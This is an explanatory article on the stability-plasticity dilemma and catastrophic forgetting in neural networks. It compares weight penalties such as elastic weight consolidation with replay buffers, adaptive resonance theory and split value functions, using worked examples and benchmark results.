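# The stability-plasticity dilemma: memory, modules and network structure as alternatives to weight-level regularisation

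## What is the stability-plasticity dilemma, and how is it measured?

The stability-plasticity dilemma is that when a system has to keep learning, the changes that let it learn something new can damage what it already knows. Stability is how well the system keeps earlier knowledge as it learns, and plasticity is how well it can still learn. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind most of today's AI, usually start with plenty of plasticity and very little stability. Training a network on new data can erase its earlier abilities within a few rounds, a failure that researchers call catastrophic forgetting or, in older papers, catastrophic interference.

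Catastrophic forgetting makes it expensive to keep a network up to date. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that a company that receives new data after a costly training run cannot simply train on the new data. Companies tend instead to retrain the whole network from scratch on both old and new data.

The name comes from Stephen Grossberg, a theorist of how brains learn. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces the phrase to a 1980 paper and gives the example of people learning to recognise a new friend without suddenly forgetting what their family looks like. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, wrote more generally that a recognition system has to be plastic towards significant new events and stable towards irrelevant or repetitive ones. They argued that a memory for familiar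 things cannot do both by itself, because it will either be too rigid to form new categories or so unstable that it keeps recoding the old ones. Their theory adds a second subsystem that detects novelty.

The problem was recognised before it was called the stability-plasticity dilemma. French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, calls it the "sensitivity-stability" dilemma and credits it to the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949. Forgetting is not always a fault. Grossberg notes, for example, that the motor commands that suited an infant's body should not go on to control an adult's.

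### Why learning one task disturbs another

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its weights. Training sets them by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. Calculus gives the direction of change in the weights that would lower the loss fastest, the weights move a small step that way, and the cycle repeats. In symbols,

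$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step.

When a network that has learned task A starts training on task B, the loss counts only errors on B. In *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*, Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues (2022) attribute forgetting to this change, since nothing in the update then preserves the weights that A relied on.

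Even a model with two weights can lose an old task while learning a new one. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 1), and gradient descent solves it by raising both weights to 0.5. Task B is to output 1 for the input (1, 0). After learning A, the model outputs 0.5 for this input, so training on B raises the first weight to 1 and leaves the second unchanged because its input is zero. The model now solves B, but its output for A has risen from 1 to 1.5. Weights of 1 and 0 would have solved both tasks, and training that alternated between A and B would have found them.

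Large networks also forget task A when they learn another task after it. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are interleaved, and van de Ven and colleagues take this as evidence that the forgetting is not caused by a shortage of capacity.

### The first demonstrations

Researchers knew early on that new learning would disturb old learning, but experiments by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989 and by Roger Ratcliff in 1990 showed that the effect was stronger than many had expected. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had speculated that the many small updates for a new task would largely cancel one another in their effect on older tasks.

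French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts the best-known example. McCloskey and Cohen trained a standard network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it had mastered them. They then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts and kept testing the ones. Within one to five learning trials, the share of correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of them right. Performance dropped sharply in the first trials even on 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which belong to both sets.

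People also forget, but more gradually than these networks. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and slowly forgot the first pairs. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a version of the same task. The amount of practice on the new list that reduced people's recall of the first pairs to about half reduced the network's to almost none. Changing the number of units, adjusting the learning rate and freezing some connections did not solve the problem. Ratcliff, who worked with models of recognition memory, found the same kind of forgetting in small and larger networks.

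These were tiny networks under harsh conditions, and French's 1999 review also reports a case where the effect vanished. When researchers first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain, later examples resembled what it had already learned and interfered little with it. But two studies from 2013, by Srivastava and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues, found the problem in modern deep networks too.

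### Between a lookup table and a fully shared network

French's 1997 paper places lookup tables at one end of a spectrum and ordinary neural networks at the other. A lookup table stores each input and its answer in a separate row, so adding a row never changes an old one. The table is completely stable, but it cannot handle an input that has no row or one that is slightly corrupted. In an ordinary network, the internal representations of different inputs overlap because they all use the same weights. This overlap lets the network generalise to new inputs, but it also means that new learning can damage old knowledge.

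The two-weight network above has this property. After task A alone it already outputs 2 for the input (2, 2), without having been trained on it, while a table holding only the row for (1, 1) has no entry to return. Networks with sparse internal codes, in which only a few units are active for each input, fall between these extremes. In work cited by French's 1999 review, they suffered less interference but generalised less well. Any method that separates old learning from new reduces how much they can share, and how much that matters depends on how much the tasks have in common.

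### Three settings for a test

How hard it is to avoid forgetting depends a great deal on what the system knows at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental learning, and illustrates them with a toy problem called Split MNIST. It divides images of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, which the network learns one after another.

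In the task-incremental setting, the system receives the task's identity along with the image. If the task covers the digits 0 and 1, the system only has to choose between those two. Learning the piano and later the violin is an everyday example, since a player always knows which instrument they are playing.

In the domain-incremental setting, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, and the model is not told about the change. In Split MNIST, the model must decide whether a digit is even or odd, whichever pair it came from. Learning to drive in sunshine and then in snow is another example.

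In the class-incremental setting, the system must choose among all the classes seen so far, which for Split MNIST means the ten digits. A system that learned cats and dogs first and cows and horses later must tell a cat from a cow, although it never trained on the two together. If X is the set of inputs, C the set of tasks and Y the set of answers within a task, the system must learn a mapping X × C → Y in the task-incremental case, X → Y in the domain-incremental case, and X → C × Y in the class-incremental case.

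How impressive a result is depends largely on the setting. If the system is told which task it faces, using a separate network for each task prevents forgetting entirely, so zero forgetting is no achievement. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that the real challenge in this case is to share learning between tasks while limiting computation. Without this information, a system built from separate parts must first infer which part to use. In the class-incremental setting, this inference is part of the problem.

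### Measuring both sides

When a trained model starts on a new task, Sodhani and colleagues observe, it may learn the new task and lose the old ones, keep the old ones and fail at the new one, manage both, or manage neither. One number cannot separate these outcomes. Let a with subscripts k and i be the accuracy on task i, on held-out test data, after training on tasks 1 to k, and let T be the number of tasks so far. The usual gauge of plasticity is accuracy on new tasks, which averages the score on each task just after the system has learned it:

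$$\text{Accuracy on new tasks} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i,i}$$

For stability, average forgetting takes the best accuracy the system ever had on each old task, written a* below, subtracts the current accuracy, and averages over the old tasks:

$$\text{Average forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(a^{*}_{i} - a_{T,i}\right)$$

Relative forgetting divides each loss by the peak it started from:

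$$\text{Relative forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(1 - \frac{a_{T,i}}{a^{*}_{i}}\right)$$

A network whose accuracy on a task peaks at 90% and later falls to 60% has 30 points of forgetting and a relative forgetting of 30/90, or one third. A network that peaks at 45% and falls to 30% has only 15 points of forgetting but the same relative forgetting. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective*, report the relative measure because the absolute one penalises networks that learn well in the first place. They trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on 100 classes of photographs in ten class-incremental tasks, with 2,000 stored examples for rehearsal. Accuracy on new tasks averaged 86%. At the end, average forgetting was about 36 points and relative forgetting about 41%, so even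 with rehearsal, accuracy on older tasks had dropped to around 50%.

Forgetting on its own misleads, because a system that learned little has little to lose. Take three imaginary learners and two tasks of ten classes each, where guessing scores 10%:

| Learner | Task A when new | Task A at the end | Task B | Forgetting | Relative forgetting | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns freely | 90% | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 33% | 75% |
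| Frozen after task A | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0 points | 0% | 50% |
| Weak throughout | 45% | 40% | 45% | 5 points | 11% | 42.5% |

The learner with the best final average ranks last on forgetting, whether absolute or relative. The final average can also hide differences between models. Van de Ven and colleagues note that a model scoring 0% on the first task and 100% on the second gets the same average as a rigid model with the scores reversed. Any measure of forgetting should therefore be reported with accuracy on new tasks, ideally compared with the score of a freshly initialised network, because over long training some networks lose the ability to learn new tasks at all.

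Backward transfer compares later accuracy on a task with the accuracy just after learning it, so it is positive when later training improves performance on that task. If a score starts at 80%, rises to 90% thanks to a related task and then slips to 85%, average forgetting records a loss of 5 points, while backward transfer measured at the end records a gain of 5. Relative forgetting also does not account for the accuracy achievable by guessing. On a two-class task, random guessing scores 50%, so a fall from 90% to 60% loses three quarters of the gain from training, but relative forgetting is only one third. Sodhani and colleagues describe a ratio by Serrà and colleagues that corrects for this by using a random classifier as the floor and joint training on all tasks as the ceiling.

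A network may also retain some knowledge of an old task despite scoring poorly on it. To detect this, early researchers borrowed a "savings" test from the psychology of memory, which measures how quickly a network relearns the old material. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything recovered it very quickly, though French's 1999 review adds that not all forgetting was so easily reversed. Accuracy measures also leave out the stored data, computation and extra weights a method needs, which matter most for systems that protect old tasks by growing.

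### The kinds of answer

Weight-level regularisation shares every weight across tasks and adds a penalty to the training loss for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Structural methods use the system's design to separate old learning from new. Some keep a memory, either stored examples or a second network, and mix its contents into training on new data, which is called replay. Others freeze the weights used for earlier tasks and add or reserve modules, which are parts of the network that only some tasks or inputs use. If the system isn't told which task an input belongs to, it also needs a router to choose the module. A third group changes the network's width, depth or pattern of connections so that ordinary training disrupts earlier learning less. These methods are easy to combine. For example, the training method that Lu and colleagues used with ResNet-18 both replays stored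 examples and penalises changes in the network's outputs on what it learned before.

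## What can a penalty on changing weights do, and where does it stop?

Penalising changes to shared weights can work only if the network can solve the new task without moving far from the weights that solved the old one. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) argued that it usually can, because a large network has many weight settings that perform a task equally well, and one that also solves the new task is likely to lie nearby. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), is the best known of these penalties.

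### How elastic weight consolidation works

The network first trains on task A in the ordinary way, and the system saves the weights it reaches, θ*. The system then estimates how much each weight matters to A. When the network trains on task B, the loss has an extra term:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^{*}_i\right)^2$$

L_B is the ordinary loss on B, F_i is the importance of weight i, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights.

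The importance comes from the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly a model's predictions depend on one of its parameters:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}$$

For each input x from task A, the network gives a probability to every possible answer y. The formula takes the slope of the log of that probability with respect to weight i, squares it, and averages the result over the answers (in proportion to the network's probabilities) and over the inputs. A weight scores high if a small change to it would greatly alter the network's predictions on A.

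These scores are only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, a table with a row and a column for every weight. The other entries describe how changes to two weights combine, and EWC leaves them out. For a third task, the system can add a second penalty or merge the two into one, since the sum of two quadratic penalties is also quadratic.

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) introduced synaptic intelligence, which uses the same kind of penalty as EWC but measures each weight's importance while the network trains, by adding up how much the weight's movement reduced the loss. EWC computes importance from the final weights, in a separate pass over the data.

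### Two weights, two tasks

The model from the previous section outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. We now give it new targets. Task A is to output 2 for the input (1, 1). Gradient descent from zero raises both weights together until they reach (1, 1). Task B is to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Plain training on B lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because its input is zero. The model now solves B with weights (0, 1), but its answer for A has fallen from 2 to 1.

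To apply EWC, treat the model's output as the centre of a bell curve with a variance of 1. The Fisher information of each weight is then the square of its input, so both weights have an importance of 1 for task A. With half the squared error as the loss, training on B minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left[(w_1-1)^2 + (w_2-1)^2\right]$$

Nothing in task B pulls on w₂, so it stays at 1. The slope for w₁ is w₁ + λ(w₁ − 1), which reaches zero at w₁ = λ/(1 + λ). A larger λ only moves the error from one task to the other:

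| Method | Weights | Answer for A (target 2) | Answer for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task A only | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Plain training on B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Per-weight penalty, λ = 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Per-weight penalty, λ = 9 | (0.9, 1) | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Penalty with the full matrix | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Separate weights for each task | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

Synaptic intelligence leads to the same kind of compromise. Each weight moved by 1 and accounted for half of the fall in the loss on A, so the method again gives the two weights equal importance.

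Task A needs the two weights to add up to 2, and it does not matter how they share that total. A penalty that looks at one weight at a time has no way to express this. In the full Fisher matrix for task A all four entries are 1, and the penalty becomes

$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left[(w_1-1)+(w_2-1)\right]^2$$

Lowering w₁ by 1 and raising w₂ by 1 now adds no penalty, and for any positive λ, training on B finds (0, 2), which solves both tasks.

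Separate weights for each task also solve both tasks, provided the system knows which task it is doing. They would work even if task B required an output of 0 for the input (1, 1). The tasks would then contradict each other, and no single pair of weights could satisfy both.

### What the diagonal leaves out

The full matrix has n² entries for n weights, so a network with a million weights, which is small today, would need a trillion. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) describes the exact matrix as intractable for modern networks, and its experiments use the diagonal, which has only n entries.

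Keeping only the diagonal loses a great deal. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) measured how closely the diagonal matches the full matrix in a trained network, on a scale where 1 means they agree up to an overall factor. The score was about 0.09, compared with 0.71 in the two-weight example. Networks trained with penalties built from the full matrix also forgot less of task A than those trained with EWC. The paper's own method came close to the full matrix's results while storing only diagonal information, so storing the full matrix may be unnecessary.

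Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related fault in their own method, EWC. They trained a network on a single video game and then added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on the weights that EWC rated unimportant did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the ratings were informative. But noise confined to changes that the Fisher estimate treats as having no effect did just as much harm as noise on the weights rated unimportant. They concluded that EWC underestimates how much some weights matter, and thought this was probably its main limitation.

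Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*, describe in general terms which changes are safe. Near a good solution to the old task, the loss on that task rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

where Δ is the change in the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. Along directions where this is zero, the weights can move without forgetting. Earlier measurements found that most directions in trained networks are nearly flat, which leaves plenty of room in principle. But each task uses some of it up. In the two-weight example, (0, 2) is the only setting that solves both A and B, so the model could not learn a third task that needed anything else without forgetting. The formula also assumes that the solutions to successive tasks lie close together. Lanzillotta and colleagues note that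 researchers often make this assumption without testing it, and that methods which give each task its own weights rest on the same approximation.

### What the first experiments showed

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digit images with shuffled pixels. Each task applied its own fixed shuffle to every image, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With plain training, the network forgot the first task once it began learning the second. A penalty that was equally stiff for every weight protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned both, and its error rate grew only modestly as more tasks followed. This comparison is good evidence that the importance scores are useful, even if they are rough.

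In the same experiments, tasks whose shuffles were nearly alike relied on similar weights throughout the network. Tasks with very different shuffles used different weights in the early layers but still shared the layers near the output, where the labels were the same. EWC can therefore keep tasks partly separate without anyone deciding in advance how to divide the network.

A harder test used ten Atari video games, which an agent played in turn and returned to several times. Each game scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. With plain gradient descent, the total stayed below 1. Agents with EWC learned several games but did not match ten separate networks. Besides the penalty, the EWC agent had a separate short-term memory for each game it detected, a component that inferred which game it was playing, and a few game-specific weights in every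 layer. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved its score only modestly.

### When the system must work out the task

Penalties look much weaker when the system does not know which task it faces. The 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues ran EWC and synaptic intelligence in all three settings, on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks. The replay method in the table stored 100 examples per class, and joint training on all tasks marks the ceiling. The figures are final accuracy in per cent:

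| Method | MNIST, task-incremental | MNIST, domain-incremental | MNIST, class-incremental | CIFAR-100, task-incremental | CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
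| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

When the system knew the task, both penalties came close to joint training. They did only a little better than plain training in the domain-incremental setting, and hardly better in the class-incremental setting. A network that recognised the last two digits perfectly and none of the others would score 20% on ten digits.

Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that even if a penalty perfectly preserves a network's ability to tell 0 from 1 while it learns to tell 2 from 3, the penalty doesn't train it to tell 1 from 2. Replay does, because old and new digits appear together in training. They offered this explanation as a hypothesis, but it fits the gap between 21% and 89% well.

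### How much of the failure comes from poor estimates?

Some of these poor results come from the way programs calculate importance. A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses only the correct answer for each training example instead of averaging over all possible answers. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show why this goes wrong. In the last layer, the importance of a weight that feeds class k is the average of

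$$(p_k - y_k)^2\, h^2$$

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k, y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and h is the signal that the weight multiplies. Once the network is confident and right, p_k and y_k nearly agree. With the same h, an image that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence adds 1,600 times less importance to the weights for the correct class than one at 60%. The examples it has learned best therefore get the least protection. In the two-weight model, which fits task A exactly, the shortcut gives both weights an importance of zero, and EWC turns into plain training.

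One remedy is to do the exact calculation. If there are two classes and the network gives the right one a probability of 99%, this calculation averages over both answers and makes the last-layer weights 99 times as important as the shortcut does. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared the options on five two-class photograph tasks, with the task known. Plain training reached 69.5% accuracy, EWC with the shortcut 83.3%, and EWC with the exact calculation 84.9%. Using only 500 examples per task for the exact calculation gave 84.6% and added very little training time.

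Liu and Chang propose a different remedy. While it calculates importance, their method flips the sign of the network's raw class scores, so that confident correct predictions produce large slopes instead of vanishing ones. They tested it in the class-incremental setting without any stored examples. These are final accuracies on CIFAR-100, split into equal tasks:

| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
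|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on the newest task, zero on the rest | 20.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| EWC | 17.8 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 13.1 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| EWC with flipped scores | 46.9 | 29.4 | 18.0 |

Ordinary EWC again scores about the same as a network that knows only the latest task. The repaired version scores far higher, though part of the gap may come from a weak baseline, because Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, a software library that, according to van de Ven, uses an even cruder version of the shortcut. The repair worked best when the network started with many classes. On 100 classes of larger photographs, with 50 classes first and the rest in ten steps of five, it raised final accuracy from 5.8% to 58.9%. Remembering the first 50 classes perfectly would give only 50%, so the network must have learned some of the later classes and distinguished them from the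 earlier ones. A penalty can therefore do more in this setting than the 2022 results suggested, but accuracy still falls quickly as the tasks become smaller and more numerous.

Later results are more mixed. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the fault to the same cause for any differentiable loss. The shortcut weights each old example by the size of its remaining error, so badly fitted examples dominate. In a small network trained with 5% of its labels wrong, the wrongly labelled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance. Wiest's correction, which divides out the size of the error, cut their share to about 5%.

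On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of objects, this correction beat ordinary EWC by 2.0 percentage points in a test with the settings fixed beforehand (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). It made no clear difference on a set of language tasks. In a separate ImageNet-R comparison, Liu and Chang's version scored 56.9%, against 59.8% for ordinary EWC. Better estimates help in some cases, but the benefit varies a lot with the task.

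Wiest points out another limit, and no version of the estimate removes it. The penalty reduces an old task to one fixed set of importance scores, measured at one point in training. Each score is an average over inputs, so it can be low for a weight that matters a great deal for only a few of them. The scores also go out of date as the network's weights move away from the values they had at that point.

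### Stable weights and stable behaviour

All these methods protect old behaviour by keeping weights near their old values. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, question whether the two belong together. They studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row with nothing in between, and worked out every weight setting that solves a given task in the two-layer case. Many different settings compute exactly the same function. If W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices and Q is any invertible matrix of the right size, then

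$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

so the weights can change continuously while the output stays the same.

The simplest case has one weight in each layer and outputs w₂w₁x. Moving the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) does not change the output, but EWC with an importance of 1 for each weight still gives a penalty of 0.625λ. Even the full Fisher matrix gives a penalty of 0.125λ, because it describes the function accurately only near the starting point.

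Something similar holds for networks with nonlinear units. Braun and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits, then altered its weights until its internal activity for 1,024 images, when plotted, formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its answers for the whole training set. They conclude that the stability-plasticity dilemma, which came from intuitions about single synapses and neurons, need not apply to a whole network.

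This is a good argument against treating weight change as a measure of forgetting, but it does not provide a method. The harmless changes are coordinated across layers, and Braun and colleagues do not show that ordinary training on a new task would produce them. They also found that an uncoordinated change of the same size can do more damage to one solution than to an equivalent one. Adding 0.1 to both weights of the small network above moves its output for x = 1 from 1 to 1.21 if the weights were (1, 1), but to 2.02 if they were (10, 0.1).

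If the goal is to preserve the network's behaviour, a penalty could act directly on its outputs and leave the weights freer to move. The 2022 comparison included one such method, learning without forgetting, which penalises changes in the network's outputs on the new task's images. In the class-incremental setting, it scored 25.6% on CIFAR-100, against 8.2% for EWC, but only 21.9% on Split MNIST, little better than EWC.

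### The case for penalties

Penalties are still attractive where their assumptions hold. They need no stored examples, which matters when old data is private or has to be deleted. Liu and Chang argue that comparing them directly with methods that store data can therefore be misleading. Penalties also don't make the network grow. EWC stores two extra numbers for each weight, its old value and its importance, and because penalties from different tasks can be merged, this storage need not increase with the number of tasks. Penalties need no router, since the same network handles every input. The system does need a signal that a task has ended, so that it can save the weights and measure their importance.

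The case for weight penalties is strongest in the task-incremental setting, where EWC came within 2.5 points of joint training on Split CIFAR-100. But when the task is known, one can also train a separate network for each task. Van de Ven and colleagues divided the same total number of weights among ten small networks, one per task, and got 76.8%, against 76.3% for EWC and 74.8% for synaptic intelligence. The separate networks were also slightly ahead on Split MNIST. A shared network can beat separate ones of the same total size only if learning one task helps with another, and on these two benchmarks the networks trained with penalties did not gain enough from sharing to do so.

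## Can a separate memory hold the old while a network learns the new?

Training on new data cannot erase knowledge stored outside the weights being trained. The hard part is connecting that knowledge to the network that is still learning. Designers have tried storing it in a list of categories that can grow, a buffer of old examples, a second network and, for language models, written notes.

### A list of categories with a test for novelty

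Carpenter and Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory (ART) keeps a list of learned categories, each with its own weights. ART finds the category that best fits an input and then tests whether the fit is good enough. If it is, ART updates that category and leaves the others unchanged. If it isn't, ART tries the next-best category, and creates a new one if none passes.

Fuzzy ART, a 1991 version, takes inputs whose features lie between 0 and 1. For an input x and a category with weights w_j, the overlap x ∧ w_j takes the smaller of the two numbers in each position, and the bars in the formulas below add up the entries. The best candidate is the category with the highest

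$$T_j = \frac{|x \wedge w_j|}{\alpha + |w_j|}$$

where α is a small positive constant. It passes the test if

$$\frac{|x \wedge w_j|}{|x|} \ge \rho$$

The threshold ρ is called the vigilance. The chosen category then moves towards the overlap at a learning rate β, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$w_j \leftarrow \beta\,(x \wedge w_j) + (1-\beta)\,w_j$$

Suppose a category stores (1, 1, 0, 0) and the input is (1, 1, 1, 0). Their overlap is (1, 1, 0, 0), which sums to 2, while the input sums to 3, so the match is 2/3. With a vigilance of 0.6, the input joins the old category, whose weights do not change, so the third feature is not stored. If the vigilance is 0.8, the match is too low and a new category is created to store (1, 1, 1, 0).

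In ART, the stability-plasticity dilemma becomes a choice of the vigilance parameter ρ. When ρ is low, the network forms a few broad categories that absorb new inputs and lose their details. Raising ρ produces more and narrower categories, until at the extreme ART becomes a lookup table with one row per input.

The order of the inputs matters too. If the same two inputs arrive in reverse, with a vigilance of 0.8 and β = 1, the input (1, 1, 1, 0) creates a category first. Then (1, 1, 0, 0) matches it perfectly, because the category contains everything in the new input, and the category shrinks to (1, 1, 0, 0). If (1, 1, 1, 0) comes back, its match with the category it created is only 2/3, which is below the vigilance, so the system has forgotten it.

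Fuzzy ART systems usually avoid this erosion by feeding in each feature together with its complement, 1 minus the feature. With a single feature, the match then equals 1 minus the range of values that the category would cover, so no category can cover a range wider than 1 − ρ. The categories still depend on the order of the inputs. With a vigilance ρ of 0.5 and inputs of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the network groups 0.4 with 0 if the inputs arrive in ascending order, and with 0.8 if they arrive in descending order. A lower learning rate reduces this dependence on order but doesn't remove it.

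The limit on range also shows how quickly the list can grow. If inputs fill the whole range of d features, covering them takes at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\rho}\right)^{d}$$

categories. At a vigilance of 0.9 that is 10 categories for one feature, 100 for two and 10,000 for four. Real data usually fill only a small part of this space, so actual counts can be much lower.

An extension called ARTMAP sets the vigilance partly by itself when the data have labels. If the chosen category predicts the wrong label, ARTMAP raises the vigilance just enough to reject that category and then searches for another. In the example, if the old category meant "cat" and the new input was a dog, the vigilance would rise to just above 2/3. Without labels, someone has to decide in advance how different an input must be to count as new.

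### A fast store that teaches a slow learner

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems, which holds that the brain learns at two speeds. The hippocampus quickly records individual experiences, while the neocortex gradually extracts what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays its recordings, partly during sleep, so that the neocortex learns from old and new experiences together.

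They illustrated the need for mixing with a network that had learned facts about plants and animals and then had to learn about penguins, which are birds that swim and cannot fly. Training on penguins alone was quick but damaged what the network knew about other animals. Mixing the penguin facts with the old ones was slower but did little damage.

The two-weight model shows why interleaving works. Task A asks for 2 on the input (1, 1) and task B for 0 on (1, 0), and training on B after A spoiled A. If every step uses both examples, the slopes for the two weights are

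$$(w_1 + w_2 - 2) + w_1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_1 + w_2 - 2$$

The slope for w₂ is zero only when the answer to A is exactly right, and the slope for w₁ is then zero only when the answer to B is right too. Mixed training can therefore settle only at (0, 2), which solves both tasks. It needs no penalty, but it is slower. With a step size of 0.1, training on B alone gets within 0.01 of its endpoint in 44 steps, while mixed training takes about 120 and processes two examples in each step.

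*Continual Learning requires Rethinking Learning Architectures*, a blog post by itsnva7, argues that a single neural network cannot be both highly stable and highly plastic because its learning is spread across shared neurons. This overstates the limit on what one network can hold, since interleaved training teaches the same network both old and new tasks. The argument is more convincing about speed, because a network has to see an experience several times to learn it, while a separate store can record it once and make it available immediately. Itsnva7 gives the example of a road closure, which matters for a day and shouldn't change what a driver knows about the city.

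### What a replay buffer costs

The simplest artificial hippocampus is a replay buffer of stored examples. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, a buffer of 100 images per class gave much higher class-incremental accuracy than the weight penalties did. Those images were less than 2% of the training data on Split MNIST, but a fifth of it on Split CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. Accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 was still 12 points below joint training.

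Replay also takes computing time. If the system gives every old task as much training as the new one, the tenth task takes ten times as much training as the first, and ten tasks take 55 units of training instead of 10. That is as much as retraining from scratch each time. Replaying less saves time but gives the old tasks less training.

Storing examples may also be impossible for legal or privacy reasons. Generative replay avoids storing them by training a second model to produce imitations of old data. French's 1997 network used an early form of this, feeding random inputs to the slow part of the system and replaying its outputs. But the generator also learns tasks in sequence, so it can forget too, and its errors enter the training data for later tasks.

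### Permanent and transient value functions

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has adopted the fast and slow pair most directly. Many agents learn a value function, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from each situation, or state. When the rewards change, the old estimates become wrong. Even a lookup table faces the stability-plasticity dilemma, because the same state needs a different value in each task.

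Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, split the estimate into a slow permanent part and a fast transient part:

$$V(s) = V^{(P)}(s) + V^{(T)}(s)$$

During a task, only the transient part learns. After each step, the agent compares its estimate with the reward it received plus its discounted estimate for the next state, and adjusts the transient part to reduce the difference. At the end of the task, the agent moves the permanent part a small step towards the combined estimate and resets the transient part to zero. The agent has to store the states it visits during the task for this update, but can delete them afterwards.

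Anand and Precup proved, for value functions stored as tables and tasks drawn at random, that the permanent part settles at the average of the tasks' values. If a state is worth 10 in one task and 2 in another, and each task is equally likely to come next, the permanent part settles at 6. Every new task then starts with an error of 4, or 16 when squared. An agent with a single estimate that follows the current task starts with the previous task's value, which is right half the time and off by 8 the other half. Its average squared error is 32, twice as large. This ratio holds for any set of independently drawn tasks, because the expected squared difference between two draws is twice the variance. If the task changed at fewer than one boundary in four, though, the single estimate would start with the lower average squared error.

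An average is a good starting point, but it doesn't preserve any particular task. In the example, the permanent part holds neither 10 nor 2, so the agent has to relearn the difference each time.

In the 2023 design, both parts could use the same features. Anand and Precup (2026), in *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that each part needs its own features. In one test, an agent moved along a chain of 20 states whose values combined a lasting pattern with another whose strength changed every 75 episodes. When both parts could represent both patterns, the permanent part kept drifting towards the latest task. When the permanent part could represent only the lasting pattern, its error on other tasks fell almost to zero after one task. The test demonstrates the principle clearly, but the experimenters knew which pattern would last and chose the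 features to fit.

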